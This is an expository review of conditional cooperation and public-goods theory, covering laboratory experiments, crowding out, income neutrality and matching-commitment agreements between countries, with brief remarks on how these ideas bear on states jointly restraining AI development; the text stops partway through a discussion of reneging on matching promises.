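# Matching Commitments and Conditional Cooperation: Theory, Experiments and What They Predict for AI Restraint between States

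## Why do parties contribute too little to a public good, and what can "I will if you will" mean?

Conditional cooperation means contributing to a shared benefit on the condition, or in the expectation, that others will contribute too. It is studied mainly in economics, where it grew out of the theory of public goods. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. For example, a dyke that keeps the sea out of a village protects even the households that didn't help build it. A contribution is whatever a party gives up for the public good, which may be money, effort or an activity. A fishing crew contributes, for instance, when it catches fewer fish so that the stock can recover.

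Each party benefits from a public good whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to leave contributing to the others. Suppose one more metre of dyke costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five households. Together they value it at 20, so they would be better off building it, but no single household will pay 10 for a return of 4. *Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter 2007), a survey of laboratory and field evidence, credits Paul Samuelson's 1954 work with the general result that voluntary supply falls short for this reason, and identifies the same tension in tax compliance, voting, strikes, teamwork and embargoes. A party that contributes nothing, regardless of what the others do, is called a free rider.

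"I will if you will" is a common answer to the problem, and it can mean three things. It can be a binding promise, made in advance, that changes what the other party stands to gain. It can be a strategy in a continuing relationship, in which a party returns cooperation now to benefit itself later. Or it can express a preference, since some people prefer to cooperate when others do, even in a single encounter with strangers.

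States that might jointly limit the development of more capable AI face a public-good problem if the added safety reaches every country while each state bears the burden of its own restraint. One state's restraint could lead to another's because the terms are enforceable, because their rivalry will continue for a long time, or because the other state is disposed to reciprocate. Evidence for one of these mechanisms is not evidence for the others.

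### Four people with 20 tokens each

Economists study the problem in the laboratory with the linear public goods game. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used, four people receive 20 tokens each, which they can later exchange for money. Each decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including anyone who put in nothing. If a player gives g tokens and the whole group gives G, that player earns

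20 − g + 0.4 × G.

The game is linear in the sense that the eightieth token in the project pays as much as the first. When each player either gives everything or keeps everything, the formula yields these earnings:

| Players who give all 20 | Each giver earns | Each keeper earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

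A token that a player keeps is worth 1 to that player. If the player puts it in the project instead, each of the four players gets 0.4. The giver therefore loses 0.6, the other three gain 1.2 between them, and the group as a whole gains 0.6. Gächter explains that an experimenter can create such a dilemma by multiplying the total contribution by a number larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players, then dividing the result equally among them. Here the multiplier is 1.6 and there are four players.

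*Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines what is now called a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If all four players are self-interested, the only equilibrium is for everyone to keep everything. A player who alone switched to giving everything would drop from 20 tokens to 8. No other arrangement is an equilibrium, because anyone who is giving would gain 0.6 tokens for every token withdrawn. As the table shows, a player who switches from giving everything to keeping everything gains 12 tokens whether none, one, two or three of the others give. A selfish player therefore does not need to guess what the others will choose.

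Yet the equilibrium is a poor one. Moving from the top row of the table to the bottom row takes everybody from 20 to 32. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. The players can see this and still fail to get there when they decide separately.

In the fourth row, three players give and one keeps. Each giver earns 24, more than the 20 that everyone earns when nobody gives, so the three gain by acting together even though the free rider earns 44. If only two players give, they earn 16 each, less than if both had kept their money. With a return of 0.4, a partial agreement therefore benefits its members only if at least three players give.

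In dozens of experiments, according to Gächter, people give substantially more than the selfish prediction of zero. Some of this giving may be unrelated to what others do. People may enjoy the act of giving, which economists call warm glow, or care about the welfare of the group. They may also simply make mistakes, and because nobody can give less than zero, every mistake looks like a contribution. The rest of the giving depends on others in some way, and the three meanings of "I will if you will" differ in how.

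### A promise that binds

Suppose that before play begins, three of the four players sign an enforceable contract to add one token each for every token the fourth puts in. Each token from the fourth player then puts four in the pot, which return 1.6 to that player. Giving a token now brings a net gain of 0.6, where before it brought a net loss of 0.6. The contract changes the fourth player's incentives without changing anyone's preferences, so even a perfectly selfish fourth player will give all 20 tokens. The others will have to match, and everyone will earn 32.

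*Preplay contracting in the Prisoners’ Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) tested a two-player version of the question of whether self-interested players would choose to sign such a contract. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-person relative of the token game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Andreoni and Varian added an earlier stage in which each player could offer to pay the other to cooperate. In theory, players who look ahead will then reach an outcome where neither can be made better off without making the other worse off. The results gave the mechanism what they call "an encouraging level of support", though there were signs that a taste for cooperation and equity also affected behaviour.

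*Explicit versus Implicit Contracts for Dividing the Benefits of Cooperation* (Casari and Cason, 2012) tests the effect of making a promise binding by comparing the same offer with and without enforcement. Two partners had to exert effort to create a joint surplus. The stronger partner controlled how to divide it and could offer the weaker one a bonus. When nothing enforced the offer, the stronger partners most often promised an equal split but, according to an earlier version of the paper, paid it only about a quarter of the time. Enforceable offers more than tripled the rate of the most efficient outcome relative to the baseline.

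The unenforceable promise also had an effect, doubling the rate at which both partners worked hard. Cooperation after a promise therefore does not show that the promise was binding, or that people believed it was. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* argues that a third party makes a promise binding by imposing fines, imprisonment or some other cost on whoever breaks it. Without such a party, a promise depends on the promiser's reputation, which has value only if there are future interactions.

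### Reciprocity for the sake of later rounds

In a repeated version of the game, the four players have no contract. After each round, they play another with probability δ. Each player gives everything until someone gives less, then keeps everything in every later round. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger.

A selfish player who keeps the tokens in some round earns 44 in place of 32, a gain of 12. In every later round the same player earns 20 in place of 32, a loss of 12. Cheating therefore fails to pay as soon as the player expects at least one later round on average. The expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), which reaches one when δ is one half. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, give the general condition for two players:

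δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

where T is what a lone defector earns, R what each earns when both cooperate and P what each earns when both defect. With the token game's 44, 32 and 20 it gives the same one half.

If the players know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to give in that round. Giving in the round before it then cannot protect any future cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A long future makes cooperation possible, but not necessarily likely. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* explains that any outcome players might agree on if they could write enforceable contracts is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. But so is everyone keeping everything in every round, and the result doesn't establish which equilibrium they will play.

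Steady mutual giving among people who expect to meet again is thus consistent with both complete selfishness and a sincere preference for cooperating when others do. Experimenters often compare groups that stay together with groups that they reshuffle after every round, but this comparison doesn't separate the two motives. The fixed groups give more in most experiments, as they would if people gave strategically. But as Reuben and Suetens (2011) point out in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, people who sincerely prefer to match others would also give less in reshuffled groups if they expected strangers to give less.

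Reuben and Suetens designed their experiment to avoid this difficulty. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first, with a 60 percent chance of a further round each time. Both players chose separately for the case in which the current round was the last and the case in which it was not, and the second player also chose separately for each possible move by the first. A second player who returns cooperation only when the game will continue is building a reputation, while one who also returns it in the last round must have some other motive. Reputation building made up 33 percent of second players' strategies, reciprocity that continued into the last round made up 6 percent, and always defecting made up 44 percent. Reputation building accounted for 64 percent of all the conditional cooperation observed, and reciprocity that continued into the last round accounted for 12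 percent.

This treatment had only 30 second players, so 6 percent is about two people and the exact ratio should not carry much weight. The direction agrees with *Intrinsic and instrumental reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014), which found that sacrifices in a different repeated game broadly fitted forward-looking self-interest, although past kindness had a subtler influence. However, Reuben and Suetens had set the payoffs so that cooperation could not be an equilibrium among players who all knew each other to be selfish. Cooperating strategically to build a reputation therefore made sense only for players who expected to meet a few sincere reciprocators. By Reuben and Suetens's simplified calculation, it was enough for about 3 percent of first players to be sincere.

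### A preference that needs no future

To find such people, an experimenter has to rule out future rounds. Fischbacher and colleagues had 44 students in Zurich play the token game once and told them it would not be repeated. Besides making an ordinary contribution, each student filled in a table stating how much he or she would give for every possible average contribution of the other three players, from 0 to 20. In each group, a four-sided die then determined whose table would count. The other three players gave their ordinary contributions, and the chosen player gave the amount listed in his or her table for their average, so any entry could cost the student who wrote it real money.

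A student who writes 20 next to an average of 20 earns 32 if that entry counts, whereas a zero would have earned 44, and no later round will make up the difference. A schedule that rises with the contributions of others therefore measures a preference, not an investment in reputation. Half of the students submitted such schedules.

Unlike ordinary play, the table also removes the influence of expectations. Gächter notes that a free rider who expects nothing from others is hard to distinguish from a pessimistic conditional cooperator, because both give little or nothing. An experimenter can tell them apart only by asking what each would do if the others gave generously.

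The difference matters because a preference for matching others can add a second Nash equilibrium. If all four players would rather match the others' 20 tokens than keep their own, everyone giving everything is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping everything. Players don't need the threat of a penalty to keep giving, but each must be confident enough that the other three will give too.

Kölle and colleagues first asked subjects whether they would return cooperation in a single encounter, then grouped them by their answers, told them what kind of group they were in, and had them play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. The chance of a further round was 60 percent, just below the 67 percent at which selfish players could sustain cooperation with these payoffs. Subjects who had said they would return cooperation cooperated 72 percent of the time among themselves, compared with 18 percent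 among those who had said they would not. When the experimenters raised the chance of a further round above 67 percent, the rates were 85 and 40 percent.

A longer future more than doubled cooperation among the selfish, but they still cooperated far less than the others. This need not contradict Reuben and Suetens, whose subjects knew nothing about their partners' dispositions. But telling people how they had been grouped made little difference. When Kölle and colleagues sorted people in the same way without telling them, the rates were 68 and 22 percent. Over 20 repeated games, people who were willing to return cooperation seem to have worked out for themselves what kind of partners they had.

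## What happens to the total when one party contributes more on its own?

In the token game, a selfish player keeps everything whatever the others do, so that player has no contribution to reduce when someone else is generous. Many public goods are different because a party will provide some of the good by itself. A country that suffers from its own emissions has a reason to cut them a little even if nobody else does, and less reason once others have cut theirs. If one party contributes more, the others may therefore contribute less, an effect economists call crowding out.

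### Two countries with wealth 12

Suppose two countries have wealth 12 each. Each decides how much to contribute to a public good and keeps the rest, and its payoff is

(12 − own contribution) × (total contributions).

Let g be one country's contribution and h the other's, so that the first country's payoff is (12 − g)(g + h). A slightly larger g raises the total, which is worth 12 − g per unit to this country, but reduces what the country keeps, which costs it g + h per unit. The payoff is highest where the two are equal, which gives the country's best response:

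g = (12 − h) / 2.

A country therefore cuts its own contribution by half a unit for every unit the other adds. But if one country's restraint in developing AI made restraint more attractive to its rival, the rival would increase its own restraint instead of offsetting the first country's.

When both countries respond this way, each contributes 4 and keeps 8. The total contribution is 8, and each country's payoff is 64. This is the only Nash equilibrium. If they could agree on an equal contribution, they would choose 6 each, for a total of 12 and a payoff of 72 each.

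Now let the first country bind itself to a contribution before the second one chooses.

| First country commits to | Second country responds with | Total | First country's payoff | Second country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 54 | 81 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 144 |

A country that commits to 6 contributes 2 more than in equilibrium, but the total rises by only 1 because the other country cuts back from 4 to 3. Their combined payoff rises from 128 to 135, but the country that committed to 6 loses 10 while the other gains 17.

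In the first row, a selfish country that could commit first would commit to contributing nothing. The other would then contribute 6, and the first country would get 72, as much as it gets from full cooperation. Being able to make a binding promise helps the public good only if the country promises the right thing, and a promise to match the other's contribution has quite different effects from a promise to contribute a fixed amount.

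Crowding out is more severe in larger groups. With eleven such countries, each contributes 1 in equilibrium and gets a payoff of 121, although each would get 396 if all contributed 6. If one country then raises its contribution from 1 to 12, which is all it has, the other ten stop contributing and the total rises from 11 to 12.

### Acting first on the environment

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens when one country cuts its emissions unilaterally. In the model, as *Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003) describes it, two countries each weigh the benefit of lower total emissions against the cost of their own cuts, but one acts as if reductions brought it an additional benefit. That country cuts more than its narrow interest would justify, and the other responds by cutting less. Brandt summarizes the findings as showing that total emissions at best fall by less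 than the unilateral cut, and at worst rise. Hoel advised that it might not be sensible for an environmental group to push its government to act alone.

When the two countries act separately, the model does not easily produce a rise in total emissions. In Brandt's version, each country offsets only part of the other's cut, as in the example above. A perverse result is easier to understand when the countries negotiate, because an early commitment changes what each would get if the talks failed. Suppose that the two countries, each with wealth 12, negotiate and split the gain from agreement equally. If failure would give them a payoff of 64 each, they agree to contribute 6 each and get 72. If the first country has already bound itself to contribute at least 6, failure would give them 54 and 81. An agreement can still raise their combined payoff by 9, to 144, so the first country ends up with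 58.5 and the second with 85.5. Their contributions are 7.125 and 4.875.

The total is still 12, but the first country contributes more of it because it weakened its own bargaining position. With other costs and benefits, the best total depends on how the countries divide the burden, and a weaker position for the concerned country can then also reduce the total.

A unilateral commitment can even reduce the two countries' combined welfare. *Optimal Altruism in Public Good Provision* (Hahn and Ritz, 2014) extends this result, which is Hoel's. In equilibrium, a country has already contributed up to the point where its own benefit from a little more just equals the cost. A small further contribution therefore hurts it only because the other country cuts back. If a unit of the public good is worth 3 to the first country and 1 to the second, and the second withdraws half a unit for every unit the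 first adds, then each added unit loses the first country 1.5 and gains the second 1. Combined welfare falls when the country that leads values the public good much more than the other does, and such a country is also the most likely to lead.

In Hahn and Ritz's model, a country that cares about the other country's payoff can serve its own aims with a small unilateral step only if the weight it puts on that payoff, relative to its own, exceeds the rate of crowding out. In the two-country example, it would have to value the other's payoff more than half as much as its own. Hahn and Ritz cite the British government's assessment of its Climate Change Act of 2008, which judged the economic case for continuing to act alone weak where global action could not be achieved.

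Brandt replies to Hoel that a unilateral cut can inform other governments about the cost of reducing emissions, which they may not know. A country that reveals only that its own costs are low gives the others a reason to leave the work to it, so it would rather appear to have high costs. But if costs are similar everywhere, and one country can cut cheaply, the others can too. A country that has privately learned that costs are low can prove it by making a cut that would not be worthwhile at high costs, and the others then cut more.

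The argument holds only if costs are closely correlated across countries and the first mover is well informed. The country that moves first is also likely to be the one most optimistic about how the others will respond, and it is probably too optimistic.

Markets can also offset a cut, even if no government reacts to it. When one country makes emissions expensive, high-emission production becomes more attractive elsewhere, an effect economists call carbon leakage. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, separate it from free riding and from the effect of changes in income. Hahn and Ritz, who use "leakage" for crowding out in general, report that simulations of climate policy in OECD countries typically put the offset at 5 to 40 percent, with many estimates below 20 percent. For single industries such as cement and steel, the estimates often exceed 50 percent but rarely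 exceed 100. The simulations are from 2014 or earlier and mostly model trade and production, so they provide little evidence of how much governments free-ride on one another.

### Moving wealth and leaving the total unchanged

Moving wealth to whoever contributes more does not necessarily produce more of the public good. If one country in the example gives 2 units of wealth to the other, so that they have 10 and 14, the poorer country now contributes 2 and the richer one 6, so the total is still 8.

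Each country also still keeps 8 and has a payoff of 64, so the transfer has made neither better or worse off. The richer country ends up no better off than the poorer one. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) call this pattern among countries the "famous exploitation of the rich by the poor".

This follows from each country's best response, which is to contribute until the amount it keeps equals the total contributed. The two countries' combined wealth of 24 therefore consists of three equal parts: what the first keeps, what the second keeps, and the public good. Each part is 8, regardless of how the 24 was initially divided between the countries.

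*The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) proved the general result, which economists call neutrality. In the model, each party cares about its own private consumption and the total supply of one public good, and takes the others' contributions as given. If wealth moves between parties that all contribute, and no party loses more than it was contributing, then in the new equilibrium each party changes its contribution by exactly the amount it gained or lost. The total stays the same, as do everyone's private consumption and welfare. This holds even if the parties have different preferences.

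Warr's proof generalises the three equal parts. The total supply of the public good and the prices determine each contributor's private consumption. Adding up all the budgets then gives an equation for the total that includes combined wealth but not how it is divided. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed under very weak assumptions that there is only one equilibrium, so a transfer can't move the parties to a different one. It also showed that a large enough transfer does change the total, because it changes who contributes.

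Compulsory contributions can be neutral in the same way. If an authority took 2 from each country and spent it on the public good, each would reduce its voluntary contribution from 4 to 2. The earlier commitment to 6 did raise the total, because the country that made it couldn't cut back afterwards, whereas countries can undo a transfer or a modest tax by changing their voluntary contributions.

### What breaks neutrality

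The most obvious weak point is the condition that everyone contributes. If the two countries have wealth 6 and 18, the poorer one contributes nothing and the richer one contributes 9, so the total is 9. Once the poorer country's wealth is below 8, it has no contribution to cut, so taking more wealth from it raises the total at its expense.

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the literature, explain that a transfer from parties that contribute nothing can benefit everyone. Suppose one country has wealth 24 and four others have 10 each, and each country's payoff is the wealth it keeps multiplied by the total contribution. Only the rich country contributes, giving 12, so its payoff is 144 and each poor country's is 120. If each poor country gives the rich country 1, the rich country contributes 14. Its payoff rises to 196, and each poor country's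 rises to 9 × 14 = 126. The four poor countries would need to act together, because one that made the transfer alone would be worse off.

Neutrality also assumes that contributing costs everyone the same. If the second of the two original countries produces 1.25 units of the public good for each unit of wealth, while the first still produces 1, the equilibrium total is 9. Moving 2 units of wealth from the first country to the second raises the total to about 9.2, because the second country produces more of the public good with each unit.

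Kessing (2025), in *Market power and global public goods*, applies this to clean-energy equipment, with China's dominance in mind. China had about three quarters of the world's solar module manufacturing capacity in 2021. If one country supplies the equipment that all others need to cut emissions and unilaterally lowers its price below cost, part of the price cut is simply a transfer to the buyers, which changes contributions one for one and leaves the total unchanged. But the lower price also makes it cheaper for the buyers to contribute, so they contribute more. As long as every country contributes, the supplier gains by subsidising its exports.

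Prices matter in another way if there are many private goods. Transfers that involve non-contributors can change what people buy, which changes the prices contributors face and how much they can afford. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* finds that neutrality fails even among identical countries if each takes into account how its contribution affects relative prices. Faias and colleagues report that, once prices can change, a transfer between contributors and non-contributors may increase or decrease the total.

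Barbieri and Malueg show that when parties have private information, crowding out can be less than, exactly or more than one for one, so the total can rise, stay the same or fall. Banerjee and Gravel (2019), in *Contribution to a Public Good under Subjective Uncertainty*, find that the total also depends on how beliefs about the value of contributing vary between the parties. When governments disagree about a new hazard, the distribution of opinion could matter as well as the distribution of wealth.

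Another objection is to the model's assumption that a party is indifferent between a unit it contributes and a unit someone else contributes. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, assumes that people also get a warm glow from their own giving, so another person's gift is an imperfect substitute for theirs. If each country in the example counts its own contribution twice when it evaluates the total, its best response becomes (24 − h)/4. It then withdraws a quarter of a unit for each unit the other adds, instead of half a unit. In Andreoni's model, crowding out is incomplete, and moving wealth from less altruistic to more altruistic people raises the total.

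### How much crowding out do experiments find?

Studies of charitable giving suggest that crowding out is small. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, cites estimates that government grants displace between 5 and 28 percent of private donations, with 13 percent for public radio. But we can't tell from these figures whether the theory is wrong about people's motives or whether charities and governments operate under conditions that the theory ignores. Andreoni therefore tested the theory in the laboratory.

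The standard token game could not test this, because its equilibrium contribution is zero. Andreoni put subjects in groups of three, gave each of them seven tokens, and built the payoff table from the same family of functions as the two-country example. In equilibrium each player contributes three tokens, but if all contribute equally, they do best at six each. In the taxed version every player had to contribute two tokens and could add up to five more. The equilibrium was still three tokens each, including the tax, so complete crowding out would leave the average contribution unchanged. The 108 subjects, all economics undergraduates, played 20 rounds and changed groups every four rounds.

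Untaxed subjects contributed 2.78 tokens on average and taxed subjects 3.35, including the tax. The two-token tax raised the average contribution by only 0.57 tokens, so crowding out was 71.5 percent. It was 84 percent in the last round with each group, when subjects had no future rounds with those partners to consider.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the floor the tax created. Taxed subjects could not contribute fewer than two tokens, whereas untaxed subjects contributed zero or one in about 16 percent of their decisions. Raising only those decisions to two would add 0.25 to the untaxed average, nearly half the gap. The floor can't explain why taxed subjects contributed four or more tokens 39 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for untaxed subjects. Andreoni also checked whether the simpler payoff table in the taxed version had influenced taxed subjects' contributions,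 and obtained similar averages of 3.35 and 3.50 with two other presentations.

Later experiments came closer to complete crowding out. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found that an imposed tax displaced voluntary contributions almost completely. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, an experiment from McMaster University, used two levels of compulsory contribution, gave subjects a wider range of choices, reshuffled the groups every round and took careful account of floor effects. It rejected complete crowding out in only one of three comparisons, the one most like Andreoni's.

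Income transfers between players produce similar results. In the experiment reported in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, some group members unexpectedly gained income at others' expense. Total contributions did not change, as Warr's theorem predicts, but individuals adjusted less than the theorem predicts. Those who lost income cut their contributions too little and those who gained it raised theirs too little, and these errors can cancel out in the total.

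So crowding out is substantial when the laboratory reproduces the theory's assumptions, and much smaller among real donors. Even in the laboratory, a single percentage may not describe it well. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) criticises the standard design for measuring crowding out only once, because people may respond differently depending on how much others already give.

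The experimenters also imposed the extra contribution or transfer, so these experiments don't show how people respond when a group member chooses to give more. Andreoni suggests that the tax may have encouraged subjects because it guaranteed that everyone else would give at least two tokens, which limited how far others could exploit a subject's generosity. He also mentions an experiment by Brookshire and colleagues in which one player had a larger stake in the public good than the rest. That player's higher contributions seemed to encourage the others to give, which is the reverse of crowding out.

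## How does a promise to match change what each party wants to do?

When one of two countries commits to a larger fixed contribution, the other has a reason to contribute less. If the first country instead promises to add to whatever the other gives, the other has a reason to give more. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* (Molina, Akçay and colleagues, 2020) analyses such promises between two countries that can cut their greenhouse gas emissions.

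The countries act in two stages. First, each binds itself to a matching factor, the amount it will add for every unit the other contributes unconditionally. This promise is a matching commitment. Each country then sees both factors and chooses its unconditional contribution, the part that does not depend on what the other does. If a_i is country i's unconditional contribution, m_i its matching factor and a_j the other country's unconditional contribution, country i contributes in total

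A_i = a_i + m_i a_j.

If the matching factor is one half, a country that gives 2 unconditionally while the other gives 4 unconditionally contributes a total of 2 + ½ × 4 = 4. Each country matches only the other's unconditional contribution, so one match does not trigger another.

A matching factor lowers the price of the public good for the other country. If country j has promised a factor of m_j, each unit from country i adds 1 + m_j units to the total, so country i contributes only 1 / (1 + m_j) units for each unit of the public good. A one-for-one promise halves the price. A country's own factor does not change its own price. It subsidizes the other country, and the promiser provides that subsidy through further contributions, not money.

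### Matching in the two-country example

Without matching, each of the two countries with wealth 12 contributes until what it keeps equals the total, which leads to 4 each and a payoff of 64. If the other country has promised to match, a country that gives anything unconditionally goes further, until

(1 + m_j)(12 − A_i) = A_1 + A_2.

Suppose both countries promise to match one for one. Each then contributes the same amount, A, and the total is 2A. The condition becomes 2(12 − A) = 2A, so A is 6. The total is 12 and each country's payoff is 72, which is the outcome they would have chosen together. The unconditional contributions can be 3 and 3, or 6 and 0, because any pair that adds up to 6 gives the same result.

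Less generous promises can have quite different effects.

| First country's factor | Second country's factor | First contributes | Second contributes | Total | First's payoff | Second's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 4.8 | 10.8 | 64.8 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 72 |

In the second row, the first country offers to match at one half and the second offers nothing. Each unit the second country gives now adds one and a half units to the public good, so it gives 6. The first country stops giving anything unconditionally and pays only the match of 3, less than the 4 it contributed before the offer. The first country gains 17 and the second loses 10, the same changes as if the second country had bound itself to contribute 6 at its own expense. A small offer to match can therefore shift the burden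 of contributing to the country that receives it.

If the second country is sure to promise nothing, the first country's most profitable offer is one half. The second country would be better off than without any promise only if the factor were above 7/9. But it can also make its own offer, and its best reply to one half is 4/5, which reverses the advantage. If the countries took turns revising their offers, the first would answer 4/5 with 13/14, and the factors would climb towards one. The bidding ends at one because, against a partner committed to one for one, a lower offer leaves a country's payoff at 72 and a higher offer reduces it.

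The countries in the model choose their factors simultaneously and only once, so this bidding only illustrates why one-for-one matching is an equilibrium. If a country could commit first and prevent the other from making any promise, it would choose a factor of one half.

### From a general idea to climate agreements

Joel Guttman proposed matching as a solution to collective action problems in 1978 and developed the idea in a second paper in 1987. Hal Varian's 1994 compensation mechanism also has a stage of offers followed by a stage of action, and Andreoni and Varian based their experiment with preplay contracts on it. In Varian's mechanism the parties offer to pay each other, whereas in a matching agreement they offer to do more of what they want each other to do. Matching may therefore be easier to arrange between governments that would not send each other money.

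According to Molina and colleagues, Scott Barrett was perhaps the first to suggest matching cuts in greenhouse gases, in 1990, and Dirk Rübbelke was the first to analyze such an agreement, in 2006. Rübbelke assumed identical countries, each matching everyone else's cuts by a single factor. He pointed out that because the countries fix only their factors in advance, they can raise their unconditional cuts without renegotiating if they later learn that cuts are worth more than they thought.

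But countries differ in what emissions are worth to them and in how much damage they suffer. Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2009), in *The Efficiency of Voluntary Pollution Abatement when Countries can Commit*, allowed for these differences and for any number of countries, and concluded that matching leads to a unique and efficient outcome with lower emissions. Molina and colleagues point out, however, that the analysis took as given the emissions countries would produce without an agreement, and needed at least one country to be emitting more than was in its own interest. Such a country could gain by cutting on its own, so part of the improvement might come from correcting its mistake. The analysis also did not establish whether the agreement would make any country better off.

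### Starting from what each country would do anyway

Molina and colleagues therefore let self-interest determine the starting point. Country i gets a benefit B_i(e_i) from its own emissions e_i and suffers damage D_i(e) from total emissions e. Each additional tonne brings a smaller benefit and does greater damage than the one before. Without an agreement, each country emits until the benefit of another tonne equals the damage that the tonne does to that country alone:

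B_i′ = D_i′.

This Nash equilibrium is the baseline. A country that joins the agreement promises not to emit more than its baseline, and both kinds of contribution, unconditional and matching, are cuts below it. If the other country has promised a factor of m_j, avoiding a tonne at home avoids 1 + m_j tonnes altogether, and the condition for an unconditional cut becomes

B_i′ = (1 + m_j) D_i′.

The two marginal values were equal at the baseline, so any positive matching factor from the other country raises the right-hand side and gives country i a reason to start cutting.

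To predict which factors the countries will choose, Molina and colleagues work backwards. For each possible pair of factors, they find the unconditional cuts that would be a Nash equilibrium. They then look for a pair that neither country would want to change, given the cuts that each pair would lead to. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes threats that a country would not want to carry out in the second stage. The game has infinitely many such equilibria, but they all have the same pair of factors and the same emissions.

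The equilibrium matching factors are reciprocal, meaning that their product is 1. The prices 1 / (1 + m_1) and 1 / (1 + m_2) then add up to 1, the full cost of a unit of the public good. For example, if one country matches at 2 and the other at one half, the prices are two thirds and one third. When both countries match at only one half, the prices add up to 4/3, and the countries together would still gain from a larger total. In the two-country example, the total when both match at one half is about 10.3 and each country's payoff is 70.5, just short of the best equal outcome.

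Molina and colleagues prove that both countries emit less and are better off than in the baseline. The outcome is also locally Pareto efficient, meaning that no small change could benefit one country without harming the other. But it maximises their combined payoff only if the last tonne emitted is worth the same to both. Otherwise, the country that would lose less from another cut emits too much, and the other emits too little. Shifting some emissions from the first country to the second would raise the combined payoff, but the first would be worse off unless the second compensated it.

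### The promise not to cut back

Whether both countries are sure to gain depends on the baseline from which contributions are counted. In the two-country example the baseline was zero, so the country that offered one half could withdraw the 4 it would otherwise have given. A different rule could require each country to keep contributing 4 and apply the promise only to additional contributions. If the first country then offers one half and the second offers nothing, the second adds 4/3 and the first matches it with 2/3. The total is 10, and the payoffs are 73.3 and 66.7. The first country still does better, but neither falls below 64. With one-for-one matching, each adds 2 and receives a payoff of 72, as before.

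The choice of baseline also addresses a possible problem with matching harmful activities. Guttman and Schnytzer (1992) showed that an equilibrium exists when parties match activities that benefit others, but that their approach may fail for activities that harm others. Emissions are harmful, but a cut below a known baseline benefits everyone, and the countries in Molina and colleagues' model match each other's cuts.

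Nobody observes what a country would have done without the agreement, and each country has a reason to exaggerate its harmful activity. Suppose the first country would contribute 4 anyway but persuades everyone that it would contribute nothing, while the second country's baseline is correctly recorded as 4. The equilibrium factors are then 3/2 for the first country and 2/3 for the second, and the countries contribute 4.8 and 7.2. The total is still 12, but the first country's payoff is 86.4 and the second's is 57.6, so the second would have done better to refuse the agreement. If states agreed to match cuts in AI development, each would have the same reason to announce ambitious plans beforehand.

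Differences in wealth raise a similar difficulty. According to Molina and colleagues, Buchholz, Cornes and Rübbelke (2011, 2012) found that matching between unequal parties often leads to inefficient equilibria in which some of them contribute nothing unconditionally. Suppose the countries in the example have wealth 10 and 14, and both must match one for one, counting from zero. The richer country gives 7 unconditionally. The poorer one gives nothing unconditionally but must match the 7, which leaves it with 3. The payoffs are 42 for the poorer country and 98 for the richer one, compared with 64 each without any agreement.

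If the countries can choose their matching factors, the poorer one settles on 5/7 and the richer one on 7/5. They contribute 5 and 7 respectively, and their payoffs are 60 and 84. This outcome is efficient, but the poorer country would prefer no agreement. If they instead match only contributions above the 2 and 6 they would have made anyway, one-for-one matching is the equilibrium. Each adds 2 and gets a payoff of 72. Two unequal countries can therefore both gain from matching if they choose their own factors and match only what each adds to its contribution without an agreement.

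### Faults in the earlier proof

Boadway and colleagues identified the correct pair of matching factors for two countries, but Molina and colleagues found that the argument for it was incomplete. The argument did not rule out matching so generous that a country would want to cut without limit, in which case the second stage might have no equilibrium. The completed argument shows that at most one pair of reciprocal factors makes both countries willing to cut unconditionally, but it does not show that such a pair exists.

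The argument that no other factors could be an equilibrium was also faulty. Boadway and colleagues calculated how a slight change in a country's factor would affect its payoff, assuming that the second-stage outcome would also change only slightly. But when the product of the factors exceeds 1, the second stage can have several equilibria, and a small change in a factor can move the countries from one to another.

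In the two-country example, suppose both countries promise to give two units for each unit the other gives unconditionally, counting from zero. In one equilibrium, each contributes 7.2 and gets about 69. In another, the first country gives 6 unconditionally and the second has to match it with all 12 units of its wealth, so the payoffs are 108 and 0. In the third, the roles are reversed. Each country would like to be the one that gives unconditionally, because the other then has to give twice as much. Overly generous promises can therefore harm the countries that make them, even when everyone keeps their promises.

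### What if a country can break its promise?

Suppose that, with one-for-one matching in the example, each country has given 3 unconditionally and owes the other a match of 3. If only one gives its match, contributions total 9. The country that reneges keeps 9 and raises its payoff from 72 to 81, while its partner's falls to 54. If both renege and contribute nothing more, each gets 54, less than the 64 it would have had without the agreement.

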